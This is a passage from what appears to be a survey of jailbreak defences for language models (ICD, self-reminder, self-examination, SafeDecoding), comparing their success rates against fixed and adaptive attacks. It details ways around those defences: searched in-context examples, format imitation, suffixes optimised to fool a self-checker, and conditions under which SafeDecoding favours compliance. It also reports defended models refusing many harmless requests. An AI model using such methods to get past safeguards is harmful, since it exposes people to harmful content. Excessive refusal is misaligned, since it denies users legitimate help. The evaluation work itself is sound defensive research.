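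The ratio of the attacker's examples to the developer's does not explain the results either. When the attacker had twice as many, the attack succeeded 46% of the time at two against one, 98% at four against two and 100% at eight against four. If the developer doubled the number of refusals each time the attacker doubled the number of examples, the attack would still succeed more often.

Without a defence, increasing the number of random examples from four to eight raised the attack's success rate only slightly, from 34% to 38%. But refusals that stopped most of the attacks with four random examples stopped almost none with eight, where the success rate was still between 32% and 34%. The additional examples seem to have made the model's compliance harder to reverse on requests the attacker could already break, so a few refusals were no longer enough.

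The search also let the attacker select examples that were unusually effective against the model. This mattered most when the prompt contained few examples. On undefended Llama-2, Zheng and colleagues found that a larger pool of candidates raised the success rate of two-example attacks from 25.4% to 61.6%, but that of four-example attacks only from 88.0% to 97.8%. ICD did best when the attack was already close to failing. With four examples, the attack was strong enough to succeed despite the refusals.

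These examples did not need to contain an answer to the request. When Zheng and colleagues removed examples about similar requests, attacks using eight examples chosen by search still succeeded every time on undefended Llama-2 according to the keyword judge, and 94% of the time according to Llama Guard. The examples apparently made the model more likely to comply with requests on other subjects too. Refusals can generalise in the same way. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a single example of a refusal worked against several kinds of request.

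The position of the examples may also matter. ICD puts its refusals at the start of the conversation, while the attacker's examples are in the latest message, immediately before the request. Refusals might work better closer to the answer, although self-reminder's final sentence was in that position and did not help against this attack.

The 16% success rate is weaker evidence for ICD if the refusals were not in the prompt during the search, because an attacker who included them might find better pairs of examples. The results with eight examples are damaging to ICD in both cases.

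A developer could respond by adding many more refusals, but every conversation would then include them, even those with no attacker. Mia and colleagues found that ICD raised the average number of tokens per request on Llama-3.1-8B from 298 to 506, compared with 321 for self-reminder, though the effect on response time was negligible in that test. The loss of quality on Llama-2 is a more serious objection, since it occurred with only one refusal.

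An attacker needs to add extra examples only to the conversations they want to attack. Zheng and colleagues stopped at eight in most of their experiments because fewer were enough. They cite earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which attackers used hundreds of examples against models that accepted much longer prompts. A developer can limit the length of user messages, but a limit strict enough to block eight examples would also block ordinary documents.

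The developer has one advantage over the attacker because it controls the format in which the model receives a conversation. The attack on Llama-2 relied on imitating that format. When Zheng and colleagues used a different model's format, their eight searched examples never succeeded, and they acknowledge that hiding or randomising the format could weaken the attack. Unlike ICD, this defence would remove something the attack needs instead of trying to outweigh the attack, though the attacker might adapt to it.

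### Nine attacks on Llama-3.1

The September 2026 results from Mia and colleagues are much more favourable to self-reminder. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 34.00% to 6.44%, while ICD reduced it to 20.22%.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 76% | 20% | 66% |
| CodeChameleon | 62% | 18% | 46% |
| DeepInception | 42% | 8% | 16% |
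| TAP | 40% | 6% | 24% |
| Cipher | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 22% | 6% | 20% |
| Jailbroken | 22% | 0% | 10% |
| In-context attack | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reminder helped against all seven attacks that worked reasonably often without a defence. It cut DeepInception's success rate from 42% to 8%, although it had made no difference to that attack on Vicuna. The models, requests and judges all differ between the two experiments, so the improvement has no single clear cause. One possibility is that Llama-3.1's safety training made it better at following the reminder's instruction to answer responsibly.

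ICD's results were less consistent. It stopped the Cipher attack, which encodes requests, and more than halved the success rate of DeepInception. But AutoDAN still succeeded 66% of the time, and PAIR's success rate hardly changed. One example of refusing a harmful request seems to have given the model less general guidance than an explicit instruction did.

The two defences also had different effects on harmless requests. Mia and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless requests, often worded like harmful ones, and 200 harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the model fully or partly refused, the share of plain harmful requests it helped with, and the average score for the relevance, quality and helpfulness of its answers to harmless requests. The table also includes results for Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller and newer model.

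| Model | Defence | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 8.0% | 2.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-reminder | 22.0% | 2.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ICD | 7.2% | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 2.4% | 3.7% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Self-reminder | 4.8% | 1.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ICD | 7.6% | 0.5% | 72.9% |

On Llama-3.1, self-reminder increased refusals of harmless requests from 20 to 55 out of 250 (22%), a difference far too large to be chance. The average usefulness score barely fell, so partial refusals may have received some credit, or the reminder may have improved other answers. The benchmark's wording also makes mistaken refusals more likely than in everyday use, so the 22% rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers would be refused.

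ICD caused no measurable loss on Llama-3.1, compared with the 38% loss on Llama-2. On Qwen, however, it caused more mistaken refusals than self-reminder did. Developers would therefore have to measure these side effects on the model they intended to use. The benefit for plain harmful requests was small in every case because the undefended models already refused nearly all of them.

The nine-attack averages measure something narrower than the results from Zheng and colleagues. If the attacks were fixed, the averages show how well the defended model resists prompts prepared without regard to the defence. That is useful to a developer who is mainly worried about people copying jailbreaks from the internet, and by this measure self-reminder stopped about four out of five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

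A persistent attacker could also exceed the average success rate by trying all nine attacks on each request. AutoDAN alone succeeded on 20% of requests under self-reminder and 66% under ICD, so all nine together must succeed on at least that many, and on more if other attacks worked where AutoDAN failed.

The in-context attack in the 2026 test follows the original idea from Wei and colleagues, and it worked on only 2% of requests even without a defence. This low rate does not show that newer models can resist searched examples. With a tailored format and searched examples, Zheng and colleagues succeeded on more than 90% of requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close predecessor of the model tested in 2026, although they needed more examples than for Llama-2.

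Other adaptive results suggest that the protection shrinks against a persistent attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, an extension of self-reminder, on Llama-3.1-8B, and a hundred attempts with the code-completion attack still succeeded on 67 of 100 requests. A system prompt encouraging refusals also failed to hinder Alotaibi and Ahmed's probability-guided search on Vicuna. Neither experiment used self-reminder in exactly its original form or repeated the demonstration search on Llama-3.1, so it is unknown how much protection would be lost in that combination.

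Mia and colleagues also tried both defences in an agent that makes plans, stores memories and uses tools. They ran three attacks on tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, MINJA plants hostile material in the agent's memory, and TRACE targets its planning. The reported percentages correspond to 52 tasks, so the table gives the number of tasks that ended in a harmful response.

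| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| MINJA | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| TRACE | 6 | 6 | 8 |

With so few harmful responses, most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest benefit came from self-reminder against MINJA, but the judge still found unsafe content in about 94% of the memory it examined, almost the same as without the defence. Under TRACE, the planning was unsafe in about 89% of cases with self-reminder and 93% with ICD, compared with 91% without either. A better final answer did not mean that the rest of the agent had become safer, and an agent may already have caused harm by the time it writes that answer.

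## Self-examination, or asking the model to check its own answer

Phute and colleagues insert a finished answer into a fixed prompt that asks a language model whether the text is harmful, and withhold the answer if the model replies yes. The checker can be a second copy of the model that wrote the answer. It reads only the answer, so the jailbreak prompt doesn't reach it directly. The check needs the complete text, so the system can't show users the answer as the model writes it.

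### The original test

Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B. Each model then checked its own answers and the other's. The researchers placed the question about harm either before or after the answer.

| Checker | Writer | Harmful caught, question first | Harmful caught, question last | Harmless flagged, question first | Harmless flagged, question last |
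|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 | Llama-2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Both models caught nearly all the harmful text, but Llama-2 also flagged many harmless answers, including one that explained how to open a spreadsheet. It did this more often when the question came first.

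Even the 9% false alarm rate would be a problem in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rare. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a checker with that rate withholds about 90 harmless answers for each harmful one it could catch. This imbalance doesn't show up in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

The harmful answers were also fairly easy to recognise. Llama-2 often sounded compliant without writing anything harmful, so the researchers selected explicitly harmful answers by hand. They tried to include GCG suffixes but could not get the optimisation to work. The test therefore measured how well a checker recognises blatant harm, not how often an attacker could get past the complete system. With only 50 harmful answers from each model, a measured detection rate of 98% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%.

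### Is judging easier than resisting?

Self-examination is based on the assumption that judging a finished answer is easier than resisting the prompt that produced it. This is reasonable because a model writing an answer has the jailbreak in its context and tends to continue as it began, while a checker starts with a fresh context and can read the harmful content directly.

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) added GCG suffixes to 100 harmful requests, and Vicuna complied with 95 of them. When they asked Vicuna to classify the same requests, suffixes included, it flagged every one as harmful. This is some evidence that a suffix can overcome a model's refusals without making it classify the request as safe.

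But Vicuna also flagged all 100 harmless requests with an optimised suffix, and 91 of 100 with GCG's plain starting string. It may have been reacting to the strange text as much as to the harmful request. Llama-3 and GPT-4 flagged no harmless requests with the plain string, so they were better at distinguishing odd text from harm, but with the optimised suffix Llama-3 flagged 100% and GPT-4 flagged 68%.

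### Fixed attacks and the two-stage calculation

An attack on a system with self-examination has to succeed twice. The model must write a harmful answer, and the checker must then miss it:

P(success) = P(harmful answer) × P(checker misses it | harmful answer).

The second probability applies to the answers that this particular attack produces. A miss rate measured on other text may be very different.

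Xu and colleagues tested self-examination against the same six fixed attacks as the other defences. The table shows the results on Vicuna, with GPT-4's average harm rating in brackets. The last column is the success rate with the defence divided by the rate without it. Since the prompts were fixed and decoding was greedy, this ratio estimates the share of successful attacks that the checker let through.

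| Attack | No defence | Self-examination | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% (4.70) | 12% (1.40) | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 4% (1.14) | 5% |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 12% (1.60) | 14% |
| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 88% (3.00) | 88% |
| SAP30 | 83% (4.18) | 16% (1.44) | 19% |
| Internet templates | 40% (3.63) | 12% (1.44) | 30% |

The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 83% to 24%, compared with 57% under self-reminder, 65% under ICD and 70% under retokenization. For five of the attacks, the success rate with the defence was between 4% and 16%.

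DeepInception still succeeded 88% of the time. Its prompt asks for a story, so the checker receives a story too. Some of these answers may have deserved to pass, since GPT-4 had rated DeepInception's answers as less harmful than those of most other attacks. Even so, DeepInception's average rating with the defence was 3.00 out of 5, well above those of the other attacks.

The share that the same checker let through ranged from 5% to 88%, depending on the attack. A developer who assumed the 2% to 4% miss rate from the original test would have badly underestimated the risk. Vicuna may be a weaker checker than GPT-3.5 or Llama-2, but that can't explain the differences between attacks.

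### The cost on Llama-2

Self-examination had little effect on Vicuna's ordinary use, lowering its MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 6.48. Llama-2's score fell from 6.38 to 1.31, close to the minimum of 1. Xu and colleagues attribute the Llama-2 drop to the checker frequently classifying harmless answers as harmful.

If each withheld answer scored 1 and the rest kept their original average, the system withheld about 94% of its answers on MT-Bench. The same calculation gives about 84% for the Just-Eval helpfulness score, which fell from 4.15 to 1.50. A system that withholds this many answers would be useless as an assistant.

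These shares are far higher than the false alarm rates for Llama-2's own answers in the original test. The wording of the question or the way the system interpreted the reply may account for part of the gap. Phute and colleagues sorted the replies into yes and no by hand because Llama-2's replies did not always follow the requested format. An automatic system has to sort replies by rule, and a poor rule could turn unclear ones into false alarms.

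The checker missed some attacks even though it flagged almost everything. It reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 32% to 12%, letting through 6 of the 16 successful answers. Because it flagged so much, the low success rates on Llama-2 are weak evidence that it could distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

### Attacks aimed at the checker

The attacker can influence the content, form and wording of the model's answer through the prompt. An adaptive attacker can therefore choose prompts that lead to harmful answers the checker is more likely to miss. These prompts may produce harmful answers less often, but the attack will still succeed more often overall if the checker misses a large enough share of them.

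Brown and colleagues tested this by using GCG to optimise a string that made the checker classify text as harmless, then using the prompt to get the string into the answer. The table compares this attack with one aimed only at the model writing the answer. In each row, the same model wrote and checked the answers. The last two rows use a variant of the defence in which the checker also reads the user's request.

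| Model | Checker reads | No defence | Attack on writer only | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Answer | 95% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama-2 | Answer | 45% | 1% | 21% |
| Vicuna | Request and answer | 95% | 3% | 21% |
| Llama-2 | Request and answer | 45% | 2% | 6% |

In the first row, the more complicated prompt reduced the share of harmful answers from Vicuna from 95% to 67%, but the checker missed all of them, compared with none under the simpler prompt. On Llama-2, the writer produced 23 harmful answers to 100 requests, and the checker missed 21 of them.

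Reading the request as well seems to help in this comparison, but it also gives the attacker a direct route to the checker. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of building a suffix for the request that would work on both models. One version minimised a weighted sum,

αL_G + βL_E,

where L_G is the loss for the writer, L_E is the loss for the checker, and the weights α and β set how much each counts. Another divided the suffix into two halves and optimised one half for each model in turn. With Vicuna in both roles, four versions of the attack succeeded on 49%, 21%, 6% and 2% of requests. A researcher who had tried only the weakest version might have concluded that the defence was robust.

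The researchers also used GPT-4 as a separate checker on some of these attacks. In the most successful case, GPT-4 missed 10 of Vicuna's 43 harmful answers, while Vicuna missed 21 when checking itself. The researchers could not optimise the attack against GPT-4's weights, so this result probably overstates how well GPT-4 would resist an attack designed for it.

No attack in these tests succeeded more often with self-examination than the ordinary GCG attack did without it. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence is worthwhile, but acknowledge that stronger attacks are possible. They used a keyword judge, so some of the answers that got through may have been useless. Still, the rise from 0% to 67% on Vicuna is strong evidence that a checker that works well against fixed attacks can perform much worse once attackers adapt to it.

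### The nearest result from the demonstration search

Zheng and colleagues did not test self-examination. The closest defence they tested used Llama Guard to check Llama-2's answers and replaced any answer flagged as unsafe with a refusal. Llama Guard was also one of their judges. The table gives the success rates from the keyword judge, with those from the Llama Guard judge in brackets.

| Examples in the prompt | Random | Searched |
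|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% (4%) | 82% (82%) |
| 4 | 20% (20%) | 100% (98%) |
| 8 | 34% (34%) | 100% (96%) |

Searching for the best set of four examples raised the keyword success rate from 20% to 100%, much as it had on the undefended model.

Zheng and colleagues had to adapt the examples to Llama Guard's conversation format to get past it. This makes the attack adaptive whether or not the search used the checker's verdicts. It also complicates comparisons with the undefended model. With two searched examples, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with Llama Guard and 68% without it. A filter can't make the same answers succeed more often, so the increase must come from the changed examples or variation between runs.

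When the attack used four searched examples, the Llama Guard judge classified 98% of the answers as unsafe, although the Llama Guard filter had let them through. The judge and the filter were set up differently, and the attack was tailored to the filter. Evidently, a similar classifier could still detect the harmful content when given it in another form.

This is only indirect evidence about self-examination, because Llama Guard was trained specifically for classification, while self-examination asks a general model a question. A trained classifier might recognise more kinds of harm, but it might also be easier to fool with unusual text. The false alarms on Llama-2 make it even harder to predict how self-examination would have performed. A self-examining Llama-2 might have blocked many of the searched attacks only because it blocked most answers of any kind.

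### A newer model, alone and in an agent

In the 2026 survey by Mia and colleagues, a defence called Self Eval, which has a similar purpose to self-examination, reduced the average success rate of nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 34.00% to 17.78%. Self-reminder reduced it much further, to 6.44%, whereas on Vicuna self-examination did better than self-reminder. The different models, attacks and judges could all have contributed to this reversal.

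The results again depended heavily on the attack. Self Eval stopped all 20 successful Cipher prompts and cut CodeChameleon's success rate from 62% to 22%. But AutoDAN still succeeded on 44% of requests, and TAP's success rate fell only from 40% to 38%.

Self Eval caused none of the damage to ordinary use that self-examination had caused on Llama-2. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests was 5.2%, compared with 8.0% without a defence. A check that can only withhold answers shouldn't reduce refusals, so the difference is probably due to variation between runs or implementation details. On Qwen3.5-4B, the refusal rate rose from 2.4% to 4.4%.

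In the agent tests, no harmful final response got past Self Eval under any of the three attacks. Without it, the attacks had produced 13, 9 and 6 harmful responses in 52 tasks. But the agent's earlier steps remained unsafe. The judge found unsafe content in about 96% of the memory it examined under MINJA and unsafe planning in about 94% of cases under TRACE, both slightly more than without the check. Self Eval also raised the average time per task from 33 to 104 seconds under MINJA and from 122 to 503 seconds under TRACE.

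### Shared blind spots and repeated attempts

If a model's training did not teach it to recognise harm in a certain form, it may produce a harmful answer in that form and then classify the answer as harmless when asked to check it. The two failures would then tend to occur on the same requests, so the checker's average miss rate would understate how often it misses the harmful answers the model produces.

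The original test provides very weak evidence of this. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 each caught all of the other's harmful answers but missed one or two of their own. The difference is far too small to rule out chance.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the value of self-examination depends on the model. They used the code-completion attack to compare self-examination with SelfDefend, again with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. SelfDefend asks a separate model whether the request is harmful, and uses the same checker whichever model writes the answer. The table shows how many requests the attack succeeded on at least once and what share of individual attempts each defence blocked.

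| Model | Broken, no defence | Broken, self-examination | Attempts blocked, self-examination | Broken, SelfDefend | Attempts blocked, SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 88 | 56.4% | 21 | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 97 | 18.8% | 20 | 81.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 | 58 | 73.7% | 21 | 81.4% |

Self-examination blocked almost four times as many attempts on Gemma as on Qwen, while SelfDefend's rate hardly changed, so a developer can't assume that a good result on one model will carry over to another. SelfDefend protected all three models much better, but this doesn't prove that a separate checker is better in general, because SelfDefend also reads the request instead of the answer, and this attack may be easier to recognise there.

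On Llama-3.1, self-examination blocked more than half of all attempts, but the attacker eventually succeeded on 88 of the 100 requests. Both the model's answer and its verdict on that answer could change from one attempt to the next.

Zhang and colleagues then set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all of this variation. The number of requests broken under self-examination fell from 88 to 43 on Llama-3.1, from 97 to 77 on Qwen and from 58 to 31 on Gemma. The number also fell without a defence, but by a smaller proportion on each model, so sampling had helped the attacker more against self-examination than against the undefended models. The lower temperature affected both the answers and the verdicts, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A developer could run only the checker at temperature zero, so that the same answer gets the same verdict each time, but the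 attacker could still keep trying for an answer that the checker misses.

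## SafeDecoding, or changing the probabilities of the first tokens

SafeDecoding changes which tokens the model is likely to start with, whereas self-examination waits until an answer is finished. Xu and colleagues based the method on what happened when they attacked Vicuna with GCG. "Sure" became by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still among the likely candidates. A different decoding rule might therefore make them the most probable again.

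### The expert copy

The method needs a second model that refuses more readily than the original. Xu and colleagues call it the expert and make it by fine-tuning a copy of the original. They collected 36 harmful requests covering 18 kinds of harm, sampled two answers to each from the original model, and used GPT-4 to pick out the clear refusals, which gave them at most 72 training examples.

SafeDecoding trained its expert model on the original model's own refusals because fine-tuning on public datasets often changes a model's wording, especially in the first few tokens. The two models would then favour different words, and combining their probabilities could produce nonsensical openings. Dolphin, the uncensored model, rarely refused anything, so the researchers had to instruct it to reject requests in order to collect refusals.

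### Combining the two models

For each token that SafeDecoding controls, both models receive the same text and rank the possible next tokens. The method takes the k most probable tokens from each ranking and keeps those that appear in both. It uses the smallest k that leaves at least c shared tokens.

Suppose c is 3. The original's ranking begins "Sure", "Here", "I", "As", "Sorry", and the expert's begins "I", "Sorry", "As", "Sure", "Here". Their top three tokens share only "I", but their top four share "Sure", "I" and "As", which is enough.

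Each token x in the shared set then gets the score

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x)),

where p is the original model's probability and p′ is the expert's. With α = 0 the scores are the original's probabilities, and with α = 1 they are the expert's. A larger α goes beyond the expert by exaggerating every difference between the two models. Xu and colleagues used α = 3 and c = 5.

SafeDecoding rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. When α is above 1, some scores can be negative, and rescaling alone doesn't turn those into valid probabilities. This matters little for greedy decoding, which just picks the token with the highest score.

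SafeDecoding controls only the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest. Xu and colleagues expected that applying the rule to the whole answer would make the model too cautious and too slow. They also relied on an earlier finding that an opening that agrees to the request is enough to produce a harmful answer. On Vicuna, raising α above 3 or controlling more than two tokens made little further difference.

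### When a compliant token still wins

Let h be a token that begins a compliant answer and r a token that begins a refusal, both in the shared set. Greedy decoding prefers h to r if P(h) > P(r), which means

(1 − α)p(h) + αp′(h) > (1 − α)p(r) + αp′(r).

Moving the expert's probabilities to one side and dividing by α gives

p′(h) − p′(r) > ((α − 1)/α)(p(h) − p(r)).

At α = 3, the fraction on the right is two thirds. If the original model gives compliance a higher probability than refusal, the expert must do the same, with a gap at least two thirds as large, or refusal becomes more likely. The table shows three made-up cases.

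| Case | Original: h, r | Expert: h, r | Expert's difference | Must exceed | Scores: h, r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.47 | −1.3, 1.6 | Refuses |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.5, 0.4 | Complies |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.6, 0.3 | Complies |

SafeDecoding was designed for the first case, where the jailbreak works on the original model but not on the expert. Refusal then ends up much more probable than compliance. In the second case, the jailbreak works on both models. The expert is slightly less likely to comply than the original, but the difference is too small to change the outcome.

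In the third case, each model would refuse on its own, but the combination complies. This happens because the expert assigns refusal a lower probability than the original model does, and the rule amplifies any difference between the two.

Changing α helps in one of these cases and not in the other. If d is the original's difference p(h) − p(r) and d′ is the expert's, then

P(h) − P(r) = d + α(d′ − d).

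In the second case, d′ − d is −0.2, so the model refuses once α is above 3.5. In the third case it is +0.2, so the model complies whenever α is above 1.5, and a larger α strengthens the preference for compliance. If the two models agree exactly, α has no effect. Whatever the value of α, SafeDecoding can only help if the expert leans further towards refusal than the original model does. Choosing α at random, as Xu and colleagues suggest for future versions, would not change this.

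An attack can also succeed by pushing every refusal token far down the original model's ranking. The shared set may then contain no refusal tokens, in which case the model cannot choose one, however strongly the expert prefers it.

### Results against fixed attacks

SafeDecoding was by far the best of the five defences on Vicuna against the six fixed attacks. The table shows attack success rates with SafeDecoding on four models, as measured by the keyword judge, and gives GPT-4's average harm rating in brackets.

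| Input | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Guanaco | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, AdvBench | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) | 2% (1.22) | 66% (1.84) |
| Plain, HEx-PHI | 1% (1.08) | 1% (1.01) | 1% (1.22) | 51% (2.78) |
| GCG | 4% (1.12) | 0% (1.00) | 18% (1.86) | 24% (2.24) |
| AutoDAN | 0% (1.08) | 0% (1.00) | 10% (1.58) | 40% (2.58) |
| PAIR | 4% (1.22) | 4% (1.14) | 6% (1.42) | 64% (2.34) |
| DeepInception | 0% (1.08) | 0% (1.00) | 2% (2.54) | 100% (3.60) |
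| SAP30 | 9% (1.34) | 0% (1.00) | 16% (1.88) | 65% (3.40) |
| Internet templates | 5% (1.44) | 0% (1.02) | 4% (1.82) | 44% (3.08) |

With SafeDecoding, the attacks on Vicuna succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time. The average was just under 4%, compared with 83% without a defence and 24% with self-examination, the next best defence. SafeDecoding was also the only one of the five defences that stopped DeepInception on Vicuna, and the low harm ratings confirm that the answers were refusals.

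SafeDecoding did much worse on Dolphin, where success rates for the six attacks ranged from 24% to 100%. Xu and colleagues still describe the defence as effective there because the undefended rates were between 82% and 100%. However, for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they mark the defended results, but not the undefended ones, as using prompts transferred from Llama-2, so some of the improvement on those attacks may come from weaker prompts. For DeepInception, the success rate stayed at 100% and the harm rating rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Dolphin had almost no tendency to refuse for SafeDecoding to amplify.

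### The cost in usefulness

SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Helpfulness scores on Just-Eval fell by 4% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama-2. On Llama-2, these losses were much smaller than those from ICD and self-examination, which badly damaged the model's usefulness.

When Xu and colleagues used the Vicuna expert alone to write whole answers, it scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench because it refused many harmless requests. It was also less safe than SafeDecoding. PAIR succeeded against the expert 18% of the time, compared with 4% against SafeDecoding, and AutoDAN succeeded 8%, compared with 0%. Setting α to 3 probably explains part of this difference, because it pushes the first two tokens further towards refusal than the expert does alone.

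The shared set probably kept the same exaggeration from causing even more mistaken refusals. When a request is harmless, refusal tokens tend to rank low in the original model's list, so they seldom enter the set. But a successful jailbreak can also push refusal tokens low enough to keep them out, so the feature that protects ordinary users also gives attackers a target.

Xu and colleagues also asked the expert to classify requests as harmful or harmless instead of mixing its probabilities into the answer. On Vicuna, AutoDAN then succeeded 70% of the time and DeepInception 98%. On Llama-2, this classifier barely changed the success rate of any of the four attacks they tried, partly because the model often responded to the request instead of classifying it. The expert was useful because it readily began refusals, but this did not make it good at recognising jailbreaks when asked.

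### Refusals that turn into compliance

In 31 of 250 responses (12.4%), the model first refused a harmful request and then agreed to it, though Xu and colleagues call these instances rare.

A keyword judge is likely to miss late reversals, because the answer still contains a refusal phrase. For example, when Guanaco was attacked with DeepInception, only 2% of answers counted as successes, but the average harm rating was 2.54 out of 5. Even if every success was rated 5, the answers counted as refusals must have averaged about 2.5. The keyword judge therefore makes SafeDecoding look much more effective against DeepInception on Guanaco than it was. On Vicuna and Llama-2, the harm ratings were close to 1, so late reversals can't have been common.

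The shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues described helps to explain both SafeDecoding's success and this weakness. SafeDecoding acts on the same few opening tokens as safety training, so a small intervention can have a large effect, but it does nothing to strengthen safety later in the answer.

Two tokens may be only the start of "I cannot". The original model then writes the rest with the jailbreak prompt still in its context. It will usually finish the refusal, but if the prompt leads it to abandon the refusal, SafeDecoding is no longer adjusting the probabilities. Qi and colleagues' experiments with forced openings suggest that the model's own safety training offers limited help at that point.

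The obvious remedy is to change the probabilities of more tokens. Xu and colleagues found that this made little difference on Vicuna, but Vicuna had few late reversals to prevent. A test on a model such as Guanaco would be more informative. It would also have to measure the effect on harmless requests, because the expert is overcautious and each additional token gives it more influence.

### The demonstration search

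Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Llama-2 with α = 4, a stronger setting than the original. The table shows the results with SafeDecoding and with no added defence. The main figures are from the keyword judge, and those in brackets are from Llama Guard.

| Examples | Random, no defence | Random, SafeDecoding | Searched, no defence | Searched, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% (0%) | 18% (14%) | 68% (58%) | 76% (74%) |
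| 4 | 34% (26%) | 82% (78%) | 100% (96%) | 100% (96%) |
| 8 | 38% (38%) | 86% (84%) | 100% (96%) | 100% (94%) |

SafeDecoding made no measurable difference with two, four or eight searched examples. With four or eight, the attack broke every request with or without the defence. With two, the attack success rate in the table rose from 68% to 76% when SafeDecoding was added, but the average for a single run fell slightly, from 63.3% to 58.7%.

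The results with random examples are more surprising, because the defence seems to have helped the attacker. With either four or eight random examples, the success rate rose by 48 points, or 24 of the 50 requests. Each increase is more than five standard errors and also appears in Llama Guard's figures, so neither chance nor the keyword list can account for it.

The gap also appears in single runs, so it does not come from counting a request as broken if any of three runs succeeded. With four random examples, a single run succeeded on an average of 50.7% of requests under SafeDecoding, compared with 17.3% without it. With eight, the averages were 68.7% and 24.7%. The success rates of the SafeDecoding runs with four examples had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Chance variation over 50 requests would produce only about 7 points, so some of the randomly chosen examples must have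 worked much better than others against the defended model.

With four examples, the search raised the success rate by only 18 points, because random examples had already overcome most of SafeDecoding's protection. The small gain does not mean that SafeDecoding resisted the search.

### Why the defence might have helped the attack

The third worked case may explain the excess. Without a defence, Llama-2 refused most requests that came with random examples. According to the inequality, SafeDecoding can replace a refusal token with a compliant one only if the expert favours refusal less strongly than the original model does. The excess would follow if random examples often caused such replacements. Zheng and colleagues do not report the two models' probabilities, so this is a hypothesis.

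Training on refusals could make a model less inclined to refuse. The expert learned from at most 72 direct requests and refusals, none of which came after a series of examples of compliance. Zheng and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, even when the new data were harmless. Llama-2 had been through extensive safety training, and a brief fine-tune could have made its refusals of plain requests firmer while making them less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. With α = 4, SafeDecoding would have multiplied any such loss by four.

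Running the same prompts at several values of α would test the hypothesis. If it is right, attack success should be near the undefended rate at α = 0 and rise as α increases. If success were already high at α = 0, the cause would have to be how the defence was set up.

Several such causes are possible. Zheng and colleagues specify α but not how they trained the expert, how large the shared set was or how many tokens the rule controlled. They also say they used each model's default generation settings, whereas Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding. Xu and colleagues found that top-p sampling made attacks on SafeDecoding slightly more successful, because the model could still draw the harmful tokens that the rule had made less likely. If the two rows of results used different decoding settings, some of the excess could come from those settings rather than the expert.

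SafeDecoding may also have changed how Llama-2 began its refusals. Its usual opening, "I cannot", leads almost automatically to a full refusal. If the combined scores favoured another cautious-sounding opening, the original model might have been more likely to continue into a harmful answer. Reading the responses would show whether this happened.

### An expert that reads the same prompt

Whatever caused the excess, the expert has a more basic weakness. It receives the whole prompt, including the jailbreak, and differs from the original model only by a brief fine-tune, so a prompt that makes one more likely to comply will probably do the same to the other. This resembles the second worked case, where the expert is a little more cautious than the original but not cautious enough.

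Self-examination at least gives the checker a fresh context containing only the answer, while SafeDecoding has no such separation. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence that checks the request instead, makes a similar criticism of SafeDecoding and two other methods. Their signal comes from the model's behaviour during generation, so it may depend on how that model responds to the attack.

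An attacker using a fixed attack cannot exploit this deliberately. GCG optimised its suffixes to make the original model comply, and any effect on the expert was incidental. The low success rates on Vicuna suggest that this effect was usually too small to satisfy the inequality. An adaptive search would look for prompts that satisfy it, which depends on both models.

To do this precisely, the attacker would need the expert's probabilities, or at least those of the combined system, which is an obstacle if a company keeps the expert private. But an attacker can estimate how an expert would behave by training one, since Xu and colleagues' method is public and needs only brief fine-tuning of an open model. If Zheng and colleagues' search used only the original model's probabilities, the examples it found changed the expert's probabilities enough for the attack to work, even though the search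 didn't select them for that.

### SafeDecoding on newer models

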